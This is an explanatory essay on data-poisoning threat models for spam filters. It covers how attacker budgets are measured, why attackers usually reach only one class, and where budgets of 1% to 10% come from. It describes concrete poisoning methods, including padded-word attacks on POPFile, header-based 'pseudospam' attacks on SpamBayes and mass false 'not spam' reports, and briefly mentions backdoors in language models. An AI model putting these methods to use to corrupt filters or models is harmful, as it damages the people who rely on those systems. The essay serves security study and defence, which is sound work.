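# The small-budget, one-class threat model for data poisoning attacks

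## Training data, poisoning and how an attacker's budget is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which an adversary adds or alters training examples to make the model behave as they want. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers, language models and models of medical and financial records.

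Studies of poisoning start from a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a common threat model, the attacker can supply a small share of the training examples, usually between 1% and 10%, and those examples must all have the same label, such as "spam". Because the attacker's examples are all in one class, 10% of the whole training set can be nearly half of that class.

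### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input (here an email) to one of a few fixed classes. The name of an email's class is its label. The two labels are spam and "ham", which is what people who work on spam call legitimate email. Given a training set of emails whose labels are already known, a learning algorithm works out how to distinguish spam from ham, so nobody needs to write the rules by hand.

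In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked a filter of this kind called SpamBayes. It counts the words in its training messages and gives a high spam score to those that are common in spam and rare in ham. A new message full of such words goes to the spam folder. SpamBayes can also return a third verdict, "unsure", when a message's score falls between two thresholds, but it trains only on spam and ham.

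Email changes over time, so a filter trained only once becomes less accurate. In the scenario that Nelson and colleagues study, an organisation pools the mail that all its users receive and retrains the filter on it periodically, for instance every week. Strangers write some of that mail, which gives an attacker a way to poison the filter. The premise that an attacker can get some messages into the training set is known as the contamination assumption.

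Spammers have long used a different attack, evasion, which disguises the message and leaves the filter unchanged. They misspell words that would identify the message as spam, or add words typical of ordinary correspondence. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) describes how spammers began in 2005 to put the message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it, and then added visual noise to the images once filters could extract the text. Evasion happens at test time, when the trained filter is sorting new mail.

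A poisoned message has a lasting effect on how the filter treats other people's mail, whereas an evasive message only gets itself past the filter. *SAGE* (2026) gives this as the basic difference between the two. If the organisation retrains on everything it receives, a poisoned message works even when it goes straight to the spam folder, because it then enters the training set with the label "spam".

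The word "poisoning" is sometimes used for experiments in which no adversary alters the training data. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) tests language-model filters against disguised spam, which is evasion, and against what it calls data poisoning, which means training a filter on one collection of emails and testing it on another. A filter may well do badly in the second test, but because no one planted messages in its training data, the result doesn't show what a given number of them can do.

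### Three axes for sorting attacks

Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, and later work still builds on their scheme.

The first axis, influence, concerns what the attacker can manipulate. A causative attack, now more often called poisoning, alters the training data. An exploratory attack, now more often called evasion, sends new inputs to a trained classifier and may observe its outputs. The second axis, security violation, concerns the kind of error. In an integrity violation, a spam filter lets spam through; in an availability violation, it blocks legitimate email, possibly so often that the filter becomes unusable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, where the attacker extracts confidential information from the system. The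 third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on one input or a narrow group of inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of them. Huang and colleagues treat this range as continuous.

A spammer who misspells "mortgage" is mounting an exploratory integrity attack. Nelson and colleagues studied causative availability attacks, which differ on both axes, and they give a motive for both the indiscriminate and the targeted form. An indiscriminate attack makes the filter throw away so much legitimate mail of all kinds that the victim switches it off and sees the spam. A targeted attack makes it throw away only messages of a certain type, so a company can keep its rivals' bids from reaching a client while the filter otherwise seems to work.

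Huang and colleagues also write the contest down as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker, who may know that choice, picks one procedure for contaminating the training data and another for contaminating the data on which the classifier will later work.
3. The algorithm learns from the contaminated training set.
4. An evaluator compares its predictions with the true labels.

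An exploratory attacker does not use the first procedure. A causative attacker may use both, but in the spam case the attacker cannot use the second, because the messages the attacker wants blocked are other people's legitimate emails.

Later work has tended to combine two of the axes. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) equates indiscriminate poisoning with availability attacks and targeted poisoning with integrity attacks, and NIST groups them in much the same way. This causes no problems for most recent attacks on image classifiers. But the attack on a rival's bids is both targeted and an availability attack, since it works by blocking legitimate mail, so the older three-axis version suits spam better.

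### Goal, knowledge, capability

Biggio and Roli reorganized the taxonomy as a template for threat models. They put security violation and specificity under the attacker's goal, and influence under the attacker's capability, along with any constraints on how the attacker may manipulate data. They list the attacker's knowledge separately. It can cover the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm and its learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, which is seldom realistic but gives a worst case. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, adds whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong, because some attacks fail without that knowledge.

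In this template, the goal of Nelson and colleagues' spam attacker is to make the filter block legitimate email. The attacker's knowledge ranges from only the language the victim writes in to the full text of an email the victim is about to receive. The attacker controls the body of each attack email but not its headers, and the victim always trains on it as spam. In the broad version of the attack, these emails make up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set.

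The threat model sets two limits on the attacker. The first is the budget, which is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. The second is that the attacker can poison only one class. Huang and colleagues briefly justify the second limit by arguing that an attacker outside the system can usually create only malicious data, while tampering with benign data would take an insider.

A one-class limit is different from what NIST calls a "label limit", under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples. For instance, antivirus engines may label the files that people submit to a shared malware database. A clean-label attack respects this limit, so that a human checker would accept every label. Both limits can apply at once, as in the SpamBayes scenario, where the attack emails are labelled "spam" and are in fact spam. But a clean-label attacker might plant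 correctly labelled examples in several classes, and an attacker limited to one class might plant wrongly labelled ones.

### What to divide by

Let n be the number of clean examples and m the number of poisoned ones. The budget is then

α = m / (n + m),

the poisoned examples divided by the whole training set, poison included. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write it this way, and the counts in Nelson and colleagues fit it: they treat 101 attack emails on top of 10,000 clean ones as 1%, and 204 as 2%. Turned round, the formula gives the number of examples that an attacker must supply, m = αn / (1 − α). For 10% of a set that began with 10,000 clean emails, the attacker has to send 1,111, not 1,000.

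Some papers divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean examples alone. *TrustRAG* (2025), which covers the neighbouring field of poisoning documents that a language model looks up before it answers, defines the poison rate as injected texts over clean retrieved documents. With 4 injected texts and 5 clean documents, that rate is 80%, while α is 44.4%. The choice hardly matters at small budgets, since 1% of the clean data is 0.99% of the total and 10% is 9.1%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that "adding just 3% poisoned data" raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. There, α is 3% if the percentage is of the total and 2.9% if it is of the clean data.

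Percentages are still worth recalculating when a paper gives counts. Nelson and colleagues describe 300 attack emails in one experiment as 16% of the original number of training emails, but the inbox began with 5,000 emails. The attack emails are 6% of that original number, or 5.7% of the total once they are included.

Threat models also differ in whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker modifies and relabels a random fraction of the existing training set. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) includes an attacker who replaces up to a fixed number of examples with arbitrary ones, and in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) the attacker changes only labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley,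 Staley et al., 2025) defines the poison rate as the fraction of all training data that is poisoned, where the poisoned data is a subset of the original dataset. The training set stays the same size in all four papers.

The same percentage budget produces different training sets depending on whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. Starting with 10,000 clean emails and a budget of 10%, an attacker who adds leaves 10,000 clean examples and 1,111 poisoned ones, while an attacker who replaces leaves 9,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned. Removing those 1,000 clean emails requires the ability to edit or delete other people's mail, which a spammer does not have. Anyone can send an email, so adding is the natural assumption for spam filters.

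Some attackers' budgets can't be counted in examples. Huang and colleagues group adding and replacing examples under an "insertion model", in which the attacker fully controls a few data points. They contrast it with an "alteration model", in which the attacker can change every data point, but only slightly. Their example of alteration is an attack on a detector that monitors traffic volumes on a network. Each data point is a slice of time, so an attacker can't insert extra ones but can send junk traffic during all of them. The natural measure of the budget is the amount of junk traffic, so a 10% budget here is a different quantity from a 10% share of training emails. With an average increase of 10% in traffic on the affected links, a partly informed attacker raised the share of later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

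Even within the insertion model, counting messages is only one way to measure the attacker's budget. An attack email can be far longer than a normal one, so attack emails may make up a much larger share of the words than of the messages. For some models, the absolute number m predicts success better than any share.

### Two classes, and several meanings of "target"

An attack on a classifier usually involves two classes. The target class is the label on the poisoned examples, and the attacker pushes the model's predictions towards it. The harmed class is the one whose examples the poisoned model misclassifies. In the attack on SpamBayes, the target class is spam and the harmed class is ham.

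The literature uses "target" and "targeted" inconsistently. "Target class" here means the label the attacker wants the model to output, as it does in NIST's terminology and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*. In the Berkeley taxonomy, a "targeted attack" is aimed at particular inputs, whatever label they end up with. Fendley and colleagues use the same phrase for an attack that pushes inputs towards a chosen label rather than any wrong label. Biggio and Roli had objected to that usage in a 2018 footnote, proposing the terms "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead. A filter with only two labels makes a chosen wrong label the same as any wrong label, but the attacker may still be after particular emails.

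The notation also differs between papers. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses y_t for the true class of the chosen test input and y_p, the "poison class", for the label that the attacker wants. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) uses y_t for the label that the attacker wants.

The target class is defined by both the label on the poison and the direction in which the poison pushes the classifier, and in some attacks these differ. Huang and colleagues describe one such attack against Polygraph, a system that generates worm signatures. The attacker sends worms with irrelevant extra features, which Polygraph builds into its signature, and then drops those features so that later worms no longer match. The poison is labeled malicious, but it pushes Polygraph toward treating malicious traffic as harmless. In one-class attacks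 that try to make a spam filter block ham, the label and direction agree, because the poison is labeled spam and pushes the filter toward classifying ham as spam.

### What one label does to the budget

Suppose that a share π of the clean training set is spam, and that all the poison carries the label "spam". After the attack, clean spam makes up (1 − α)π of the training set and poison makes up α. The poisoned share of the spam class is therefore

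α / (α + (1 − α)π).

The denominator is the fraction of the whole set labelled "spam" after poisoning. An attacker who spread the same poison over both classes in proportion to their size would hold a share α of each. Putting it all in one class raises the attacker's share of that class to α divided by the class's fraction of the poisoned set, and leaves the other class clean.

How much this matters depends on π, which varies considerably between the collections researchers use. Tang and Li report that spam makes up about half of the Enron email collection, 468 of the 2,827 messages in LingSpam, and roughly 13.4% of the 5,572 text messages in the SMS Spam Collection. Nelson and colleagues ran their broad attack with training sets that were 50% and 75% spam.

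| Clean training set | Spam share before the attack (π) | Poison in the spam class, α = 1% | Poison in the spam class, α = 10% | Spam share after the attack, α = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam-heavy inbox | 75% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 77.5% |
| Balanced set, such as Enron | 50% | 2.0% | 18.2% | 55.0% |
| LingSpam | 16.6% | 5.8% | 40.2% | 24.9% |
| SMS Spam Collection | 13.4% | 7.0% | 45.3% | 22.1% |

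In the SMS collection, a budget of 10% means about 619 poisoned messages. The clean set has only about 747 spam messages, so the attacker would have written nearly half of the training messages labelled spam. The poison makes up half of the class when α = π / (1 + π), where α is the poisoned share of the whole training set and π is the class's share of the clean data. This is 11.8% for the SMS collection and 33.3% for a balanced set. The attacker's share of the class far exceeds the budget only when the class is small. With the same 10% budget, an insider who could plant ham-labelled messages in the SMS collection would have written only 11.4% of the ham class.

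These figures assume that the attacker adds messages, but they also hold, on average, if the attacker overwrites messages picked at random from both classes and labels the results "spam". If the attacker relabels ham as spam instead, their share of the spam class is α / (α + π), which is slightly lower, at 42.7% for the SMS collection with a 10% budget. If they overwrite only spam messages, their share is α / π, or 74.6%. Two papers can therefore report the same 10% on the same data when the attacker controls less than half of the spam class in one and about three quarters of it in the other.

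Whether the poisoned share of the class or of the whole training set matters more depends on the learning algorithm. SpamBayes computes a word's raw score by comparing its frequency in spam with its frequency in ham. If a word never occurs in clean spam and the attacker puts it in every poisoned message, its frequency in spam equals the poisoned share of the spam class, whatever the size of the ham class. A classifier that minimises its average error over all training examples, as neural networks commonly do, instead gives the poison a total weight of α, its share of the whole set. For such a model, the class share is better read as a measure of how much clean data in the class counteracts the poison.

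The attack also shifts the balance between the classes, as the last column of the table shows. At a budget of 10%, a balanced training set becomes 55% spam, and the odds that a training message in the SMS collection is spam nearly double, from about 0.15 to 0.28. This shift occurs whatever the poisoned messages contain. A classifier that learns these odds will lean towards "spam" in doubtful cases, as the attacker wants.

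It is hard to say how strong that lean can be. *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, reports the most dramatic numbers. A classifier trained on far more spam than non-spam wrongly flagged 70.79% of the legitimate messages in a balanced test set, while one trained on balanced data flagged 0.74%. But *SpamDam* balanced both the training and test sets by adding ordinary tweets as non-spam, so only the second classifier had seen tweets labelled as harmless. On the original test data, without the added tweets, balancing the training data lowered the false-alarm rate from 7.49% to 4.25% and the share of spam caught from 99.5% to 96.4%. Giving the scarcer non-spam class more weight during training, without adding messages, made the false alarms worse. This suggests that the variety of the legitimate messages matters more than the ratio of spam to non-spam.

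An experiment that adds poison and reports the rise in blocked ham therefore measures the combined effect of the attack messages' content and the extra weight of the spam label. Comparing the poisoned filter with one trained on the same clean set plus m ordinary spam messages would separate the two effects.

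## Why the attacker can usually reach only one class

An outsider can send an email, but the victim or the victim's filter decides whether the training set records it as spam or ham. The class an attacker can poison therefore depends on how the victim collects and labels the data.

For their attack on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim always trains on attack mail as spam. They present this as a restriction on the attacker. The attacks could succeed without it, and attack mail labelled as ham could have a more powerful effect by getting spam into the inbox.

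### Three routes into the training set

Nelson and colleagues describe three ways for attack mail to enter the training set, and the label comes about differently in each.

The victim may retrain on all incoming mail, in which case every message enters the training set and only its label is uncertain. According to Blaine Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), many users let the filter's verdicts stand as labels and correct by hand the messages that it got wrong or marked "unsure". An attack message that lands in the spam folder becomes a spam example. One that reaches the inbox becomes a spam example only if the user corrects the verdict before the next retraining, and otherwise it counts as ham. The attacker is therefore limited to the spam class only if users catch these mistakes in time.

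The victim may instead label a training set by hand. They will then correctly label attack emails "spam", since these are unsolicited mail from strangers, perhaps with ordinary marketing text in it. More careful labelling doesn't help, because the attack works through the correct label. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) adds that only the most sophisticated users would have any idea which spam messages might damage a filter, so users are unlikely to remove them.

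The victim may instead retrain only on the filter's mistakes. A message that the filter catches never enters the training set, so the attacker has to write a message that gets past the filter and then damages the filter once the user has marked the message as spam. Nelson and colleagues thought this attack was possible but did not test it. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) had carried it out on another filter two years earlier, in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*.

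POPFile counts every repetition of a word in a message, whereas SpamBayes records only whether the word appears. Guillion and Graham-Cumming found that "one" had a ham probability of only 0.536 in mail belonging to one of them, yet adding it 1,000 times to a pharmacy advert was enough to get the advert into the inbox. When the user corrects the mistake, POPFile adds 1,000 to the word's spam count. They then sent three spam messages padded with 1,000 repetitions of "thanks", "next" and "end", and marked each one as spam after POPFile had let it through. These corrections put the poison into POPFile's training data, and it then blocked a short legitimate email that contained those words and that it had previously classified as ham with near certainty. They had picked the words to match that email, so this is a demonstration on one message and gives no error rate.

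### Why users seldom label spam as ham

Huang and colleagues argue that the attacker's limits depend on the application. Individuals and small organisations use SpamBayes to filter their own mail and have no reason to sabotage it, so an attacker who wants a wrong label has to trick them. Users are hard to trick into marking an advert as legitimate, but they can more easily be tricked into marking something harmless as spam, for instance if the attacker scrambles a legitimate message and adds spam-like elements. Huang and colleagues concluded that attacks needing spam labelled as legitimate were unrealistic in this setting, and studied attacks that block legitimate mail instead.

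Sources disagree slightly about whether the "spam" label is true. According to the 2008 paper, attack emails really are spam. Huang and colleagues write that a user would probably "mislabel" them, while *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later chapter on the same attack, describes them as spam that an uninformed user would likely recognise as such. An email that consists of an English dictionary and advertises nothing is hard to classify. The disagreement matters little to the attacker, who only needs to predict the label.

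The limit on headers exists for a similar reason. A sender controls the text of an email but not its exact route, its exact arrival time, or the information that mail relays add on the way.

Huang and colleagues contrast this with their network-traffic detector, which learns from unlabelled traffic. An attacker doesn't need to trick a user or get a label right, so they could try either to hide malicious traffic or to have harmless traffic blocked.

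*SpamDam* makes a similar argument about text messages. It gathers spam from Twitter and Weibo posts in which people complain about texts they received, often with a screenshot. Anyone can post false reports from many accounts, without knowing who is collecting them. Legitimate texts come from end users' phones, so an attacker would have to control many users to plant many of them. *SpamDam* treats this as unlikely because it would be expensive.

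Unlike in email, the person who submits the message here also supplies the label, so a false report can put an ordinary text in the spam class. How hard it is for an attacker to reach the legitimate class depends on where the collector finds legitimate examples.

### Writing the restriction as a formula

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, provide notation for this kind of limit. Let Y be an example's true class, either legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and let X be its features. A third variable, A, is T if the attacker has manipulated the example and F if not. The examples in a class then follow a mixture of two distributions:

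p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = T) p(A = T | Y) + p(X | Y, A = F) p(A = F | Y).

The first term describes the attacker's examples, and the second describes the untouched ones, which keep their original distribution. The weight p(A = T | Y) is the share of class Y that the attacker controls. If the attacker cannot touch legitimate email, p(A = T | Y = L) = 0, and the distribution of the legitimate class does not change.

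The budget α is the attacker's share of each class, weighted by the size of that class and added up. With only the malicious class open to the attacker, it reduces to

α = p(Y = M) × p(A = T | Y = M).

For the SMS Spam Collection with a 10% budget, this is 22.1% × 45.3%, or 10%.

The same notation covers attacks on training data and on test data, and the spam example from Biggio and colleagues is an attack on test data. Their spammer leaves the training set alone and alters every spam message that the trained filter will see, adding words typical of ham and disguising words typical of spam. Changing between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the classifier, let all the spam through. Because this is evasion, the result does not measure how much poisoned training data a filter can withstand.

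Biggio and colleagues' poisoning example is a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. It trains on packets collected during operation and treats them as harmless. The attacker injects packets with the same byte frequencies as real intrusions. The bytes could be shuffled so that the packets do no damage and give the operator no reason to discard them. Starting from 20,000 legitimate packets, Biggio and colleagues raised the attacker's share of the training set from zero to 50%. With one setting of the learning algorithm, the detector's performance dropped sharply, and at about 1% poison it was already worse than that of a detector with a smoother decision function. The smoother detector's performance hardly changed until the share passed 30%.

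In this example, too, p(A = T | Y = L) = 0, because the attacker alters no legitimate traffic. Yet the detector trains on the injected packets as normal. Both are possible because Y is the true class, which may differ from the label in the training set. The probability for the legitimate class can therefore be zero in attacks with opposite effects. Spam-labelled poison can make a filter block ham, while malicious packets learned as normal can make a detector miss intrusions.

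To express the one-class limit, the formula has to use the recorded label. Writing Ỹ for that label, the spam-filter threat model requires

p(A = T | Ỹ = ham) = 0.

Whether an attacker can reach only one class depends on how the victim labels data as well as on what the attacker can write. A spammer who can produce only spam still reaches the ham class if the victim labels some of that spam as ham.

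### What spam-labelled poison can do

Spam-labelled poison teaches a filter that the words in it indicate spam, so the filter tends to block legitimate mail containing those words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The experiment is older than the 2006 worm-signature attack that NIST gives as the first known case of poisoning.

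Blocking ham can indirectly get spam read if the victim stops using the filter. Spam-labelled poison can also get spam delivered directly, by dilution, but this is very inefficient. Suppose that a word occurs in 10% of spam and 1% of ham. SpamBayes gives it a raw spam score of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91. Each extra spam message without the word makes the word rarer in spam and lowers its score. In a balanced training set, an attacker with a 10% budget could lower the score only to 0.89. To reach a neutral 0.5, the attacker would have to make the spam class ten times as large, which requires a budget of about 82%.

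Graham-Cumming tried dilution on a simple Bayesian filter that trained on every message it received, using its own classifications as labels. He tested it on 10,075 of his own emails, 3,417 of them spam, and added attack messages that each had the header of a real spam message and one random eight-letter string as the body. Because of the headers, the filter always classified these messages as spam and trained on them as spam. After 341,700 attack messages, which made up 97% of the mail the filter had processed in the test, it let through 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages, compared with about 7 before. The filter had also become slightly better at recognising ham, and Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical.

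### Poison with a ham label

To get spam delivered on a small budget, an attacker generally needs poison that the victim records as ham. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) presents three attacks on SpamBayes, the third of which gets spam into the victim's inbox. Nelson describes this attack fully in his thesis, where he calls it "pseudospam".

The text of the attack emails comes from newspaper articles, books or ordinary correspondence and contains no advertising, so a user may take them for legitimate mail, or may not bother to correct the filter before it retrains. The emails share headers with the spammer's later adverts. SpamBayes reads headers as well as text, so it learns that these headers indicate ham and lets the adverts through. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because mail from the same sender tends to carry similar headers.

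Nelson simulated this with an inbox of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. He made the poison by attaching the target, the header of one spam message, to the text of legitimate emails. Without the attack, SpamBayes missed about 10% of the target spam, counting "unsure" verdicts as misses. When poison made up 1% of the training set, it missed more than 80%. (The thesis calls this "a few hundred" emails but elsewhere equates 1% of the same inbox with 101.) At just under 10% poison, it missed close to 90%. Spam from other senders and ordinary legitimate email were almost unaffected, which would make the attack hard to notice.

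Nelson also tested what happens if users recognize the attack emails and label them as spam. The filter then did worse on ordinary spam, missing nearly 15% of it as the number of attack emails grew, which surprised him. Dilution would tend to cause this, since the borrowed texts lack the usual vocabulary of spam, but he did not test that explanation.

Nelson considers the motivation for this attack "less compelling" than for the attacks that block ham, because there is no reason to believe that users would train on arbitrary messages as ham. His experiment measures the damage once the attacker's messages are labelled ham, but not how often real users would label them that way. A filter that trains on its own verdicts, like the one in Graham-Cumming's test, doesn't need a user to supply the label. It learns any message that gets past it as ham, so a successful evasion becomes ham-labelled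 poison.

### When the attacker can press "not spam"

The argument that users won't sabotage their own filter assumes that the attacker isn't one of them. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues conceded that web-based mail changes the situation "dramatically", since many of its users may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose. They classed this as an insider threat and left it for later work. On a public mail service, anyone can become an insider by opening an account. A spammer with enough accounts can send spam to them and then report it as legitimate.

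In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He also describes people using feedback systems to get legitimate content treated as abusive, for example to harm a competitor or take revenge.

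Bursztein does not say what share of Gmail's training data the false reports made up, or whether any of the four attempts shifted the filter, which had safeguards against them. The incidents are good evidence that spammers want the ham label and can submit it in bulk, but not evidence that they could poison 1% or 10% of the training data, or that the attacks worked.

Field evidence for spam-labelled poison is weaker. Nelson reproduces several emails his colleagues had received, mostly full of rare words, which he suspected were attempts to poison their filters. He had not seen such messages in the numbers needed to affect a large commercial filter. The better-documented attempts on a large service relied on non-spam labels, which the SpamBayes threat model excludes.

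The route by which labels reach the training set determines which classes are open to an attacker:

| How the victim obtains labels | Who can poison the spam class | Who can poison the ham class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users label their own mail by hand | Any sender | A sender who fools the users |
| The filter trains on its own verdicts | Any sender whose message the filter catches | Any sender whose message gets past the filter |
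| The filter trains only on mistakes that users correct | A sender whose message first gets past the filter | A sender whose message the filter blocks and the user rescues |
| Public spam reports, with legitimate texts from users' phones | Anyone who can post a report | Someone who controls many users' phones |
| A public mail service with "spam" and "not spam" buttons | Any sender or account holder | Any account holder |

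A campaign of false "not spam" reports still fits the one-class threat model in one respect: all of its poison carries the same label. The target class is now ham, and the harmed class is spam. If ham is the larger class, the attacker can poison a smaller share of it than of spam with the same budget.

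## Where budgets of 1% to 10% come from

A budget of 5% can reflect how much data an attacker has the resources to poison, what budgets other researchers have tested, or how much of the victim's data comes from outside. These three bases give different numbers, and papers don't always make clear which one they rely on.

An attacker can add only as many poisoned examples, m, as their money, accounts or time allow. The poisoned percentage of the training data also depends on how much clean data the victim trains on. For example, if an organisation receives 10,000 clean emails a week and an attacker sends 1,111 more in a single week, the attacker's emails make up 10% of that week's mail. If the filter trains on all the mail the organisation has received, this share falls to 1.1% once ten weeks of mail have accumulated, even if nobody notices the attack. If the filter trains only on the latest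 week, the share is 10% for one week and zero afterwards.

### What an attacker can afford

*SpamDam* bases its budget on the number of social-media accounts an attacker might control. It assumes up to hundreds of accounts, and on that basis calls a poisoning rate of 5% or less practical. Its collection of spam texts reported on Twitter and Weibo contains 76,577 distinct messages from 60,941 accounts. The paper doesn't show how hundreds of accounts could supply 5% of the messages, and at ordinary posting rates they would supply a smaller share.

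The average account contributed 1.26 messages. Three hundred accounts posting at that rate would supply 377 messages, or 0.5% of the reported spam, counting the attacker's messages in the total. Nine hundred accounts would reach 1.5%. The table shows what higher shares would require, assuming all 76,577 messages in the collection are genuine reports.

| Attacker's share of the reported spam | Poisoned messages needed | Messages per account, with 300 accounts | Accounts needed at the average rate |
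| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 385 | 1.3 | 306 |
| 1% | 774 | 2.6 | 616 |
| 5% | 4,030 | 13.4 | 3,207 |
| 10% | 8,509 | 28.4 | 6,771 |
| 50% | 76,577 | 255 | 60,941 |

To reach 5%, an attacker needs either about 13 messages from each of 300 accounts or a little over 3,000 accounts posting at the average rate. Thirteen messages is more than ten times what the average account posted, though it comes to only one every five months over the 69-month collection. The messages also have to differ from one another, because *SpamDam* counts only distinct texts, and each post needs a screenshot that the paper's image classifier labels as a spam text. A patient attacker with hundreds of accounts could probably manage this, so 5% is defensible as an upper limit, but it looks several times too high as an estimate of what such an attacker would typically achieve.

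That conclusion depends on the victim training on nearly six years of reports. In the second half of 2022, *SpamDam* found 6,144 spam messages on Weibo. If a filter trained on those alone, an attacker could reach 5% with 323 messages, or about one from each of 300 accounts. Spam changes quickly, so a victim has good reason to prefer recent data, but this shorter collection period makes the same attacker about ten times as powerful.

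The 5% is also a share of the spam messages, not of the whole training set. The difference is small here because spam makes up 91% of *SpamDam*'s labelled data, so 5% of the spam is about 4.6% of all the data. In a balanced training set, it would be about 2.6%.

*SpamDam* tests rates of up to 60% but describes rates above 50% as impractical. The last row of the table supports this, since at 50% the attacker would need as many accounts as there were real people complaining. The low end matters more for security, because a backdoor worked on about half of the chosen messages when the attacker controlled 1% of the spam.

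Sending email requires no platform account, so the number of messages is a weaker constraint. The amount of spam the victim already receives is a better check on plausibility. The corpus that Nelson and colleagues used for their SpamBayes experiments contains 92,189 emails, 57% of them spam. An attacker who controlled 10% of such a training set would have to send about one in six of its spam messages. A large spam operation might send one organisation that much. A company that wants to block a rival's bids without drawing attention would have more trouble explaining the sudden extra volume.

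When developers download training data from the web, an attacker's budget can be a sum of money, and the share of data poisoned can be far below 1%. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

### What researchers usually test

Nelson and colleagues tested their broad attack at six budgets between 0.1% and 10%, and their attack on a particular email at budgets from 2% to 50% in steps of two percentage points. They present both ranges as experimental settings, not as estimates of what a real spammer could send. Testing a range is a reasonable way to see how the damage grows, but the top of the range is weak evidence of how much an attacker is likely to control.

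Other researchers have often used larger budgets. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) sorted the papers from Cinà and colleagues' poisoning survey by how much training data the attacker altered. In 13 of 16 papers on attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data, and in the other 3 the attacker altered more. (Their summary table adds one paper, in which the attacker altered less than 10%.) In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered 10% to 30%, and in the other 12 the attacker altered less than 10%.

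By that standard, 1% to 10% is a modest budget. The gap between the two groups of papers also makes sense, because an attack on general accuracy has to outweigh the clean data over a broad class of inputs, while a backdoor only has to teach the model about a trigger that clean data rarely contains.

The count has limits. The survey by Cinà and colleagues concentrates on image recognition, so it is a poor guide to spam filters. Grosse and colleagues also put each paper in a single band, even though a paper may test many budgets, so the count doesn't show the smallest budget that did damage. They mention a few papers on images and 3D scans whose attackers needed less than 3%, and call for more work of that kind.

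Research on language models has settled on lower budgets. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) reports that earlier work on backdoors in these models mostly used 5% or less. It attributes this to the need for stealth, since an outsider has to get poison past the people who build the model, and a large amount would alert them. *SpamDam* also arrives at 5%, but from the number of accounts. The agreement is weak support for the figure, because one argument concerns what the victim would notice and the other what the attacker can produce, and neither leads to 5% in particular.

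Conventions like this tend to last because researchers comparing a new attack with an old one have to run both at the same budget, whether or not an attacker could reach that budget in practice.

### How much outside data organisations use

Grosse and colleagues also surveyed 271 people who build AI systems at work, recruiting them between April and July 2023 through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and respondents who worked on several projects chose one to answer about. Just over half had models in production. About 14% worked in cybersecurity, and the survey reported no results specifically for spam filters.

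When asked whether third parties could access the training data, 71.6% of respondents said no, and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favor.

However, the question does not separate reading data from changing them, and a poisoner needs to change them. If a company publishes its dataset, anyone can download it, but a stranger still can't edit the company's own copy. The opposite case matters more, because a company may keep its final training set private after filling it with material from the web, where an attacker can plant something before the company collects it.

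For this reason, Grosse and colleagues also asked what fraction of the training data came from public sources, such as the internet. Educated guesses were enough. The answers came out as follows:

| Share of training data from public sources | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.3% |
| Some, but under 10% | 20.4% |
| 10% to 50% | about 10.7% |
| Over 50%, or unknown | 18% |
| No answer | 20.7% |

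The third row is approximate because the answer options jumped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%". Grosse and colleagues give 10.7% of practitioners as an upper limit for the band from 10% to 30%, and about the same share remains for everything between 10% and 50% after subtracting the other rows. So the band most of the poisoning papers studied was the least common among practitioners, who tended to use either little public data or a lot.

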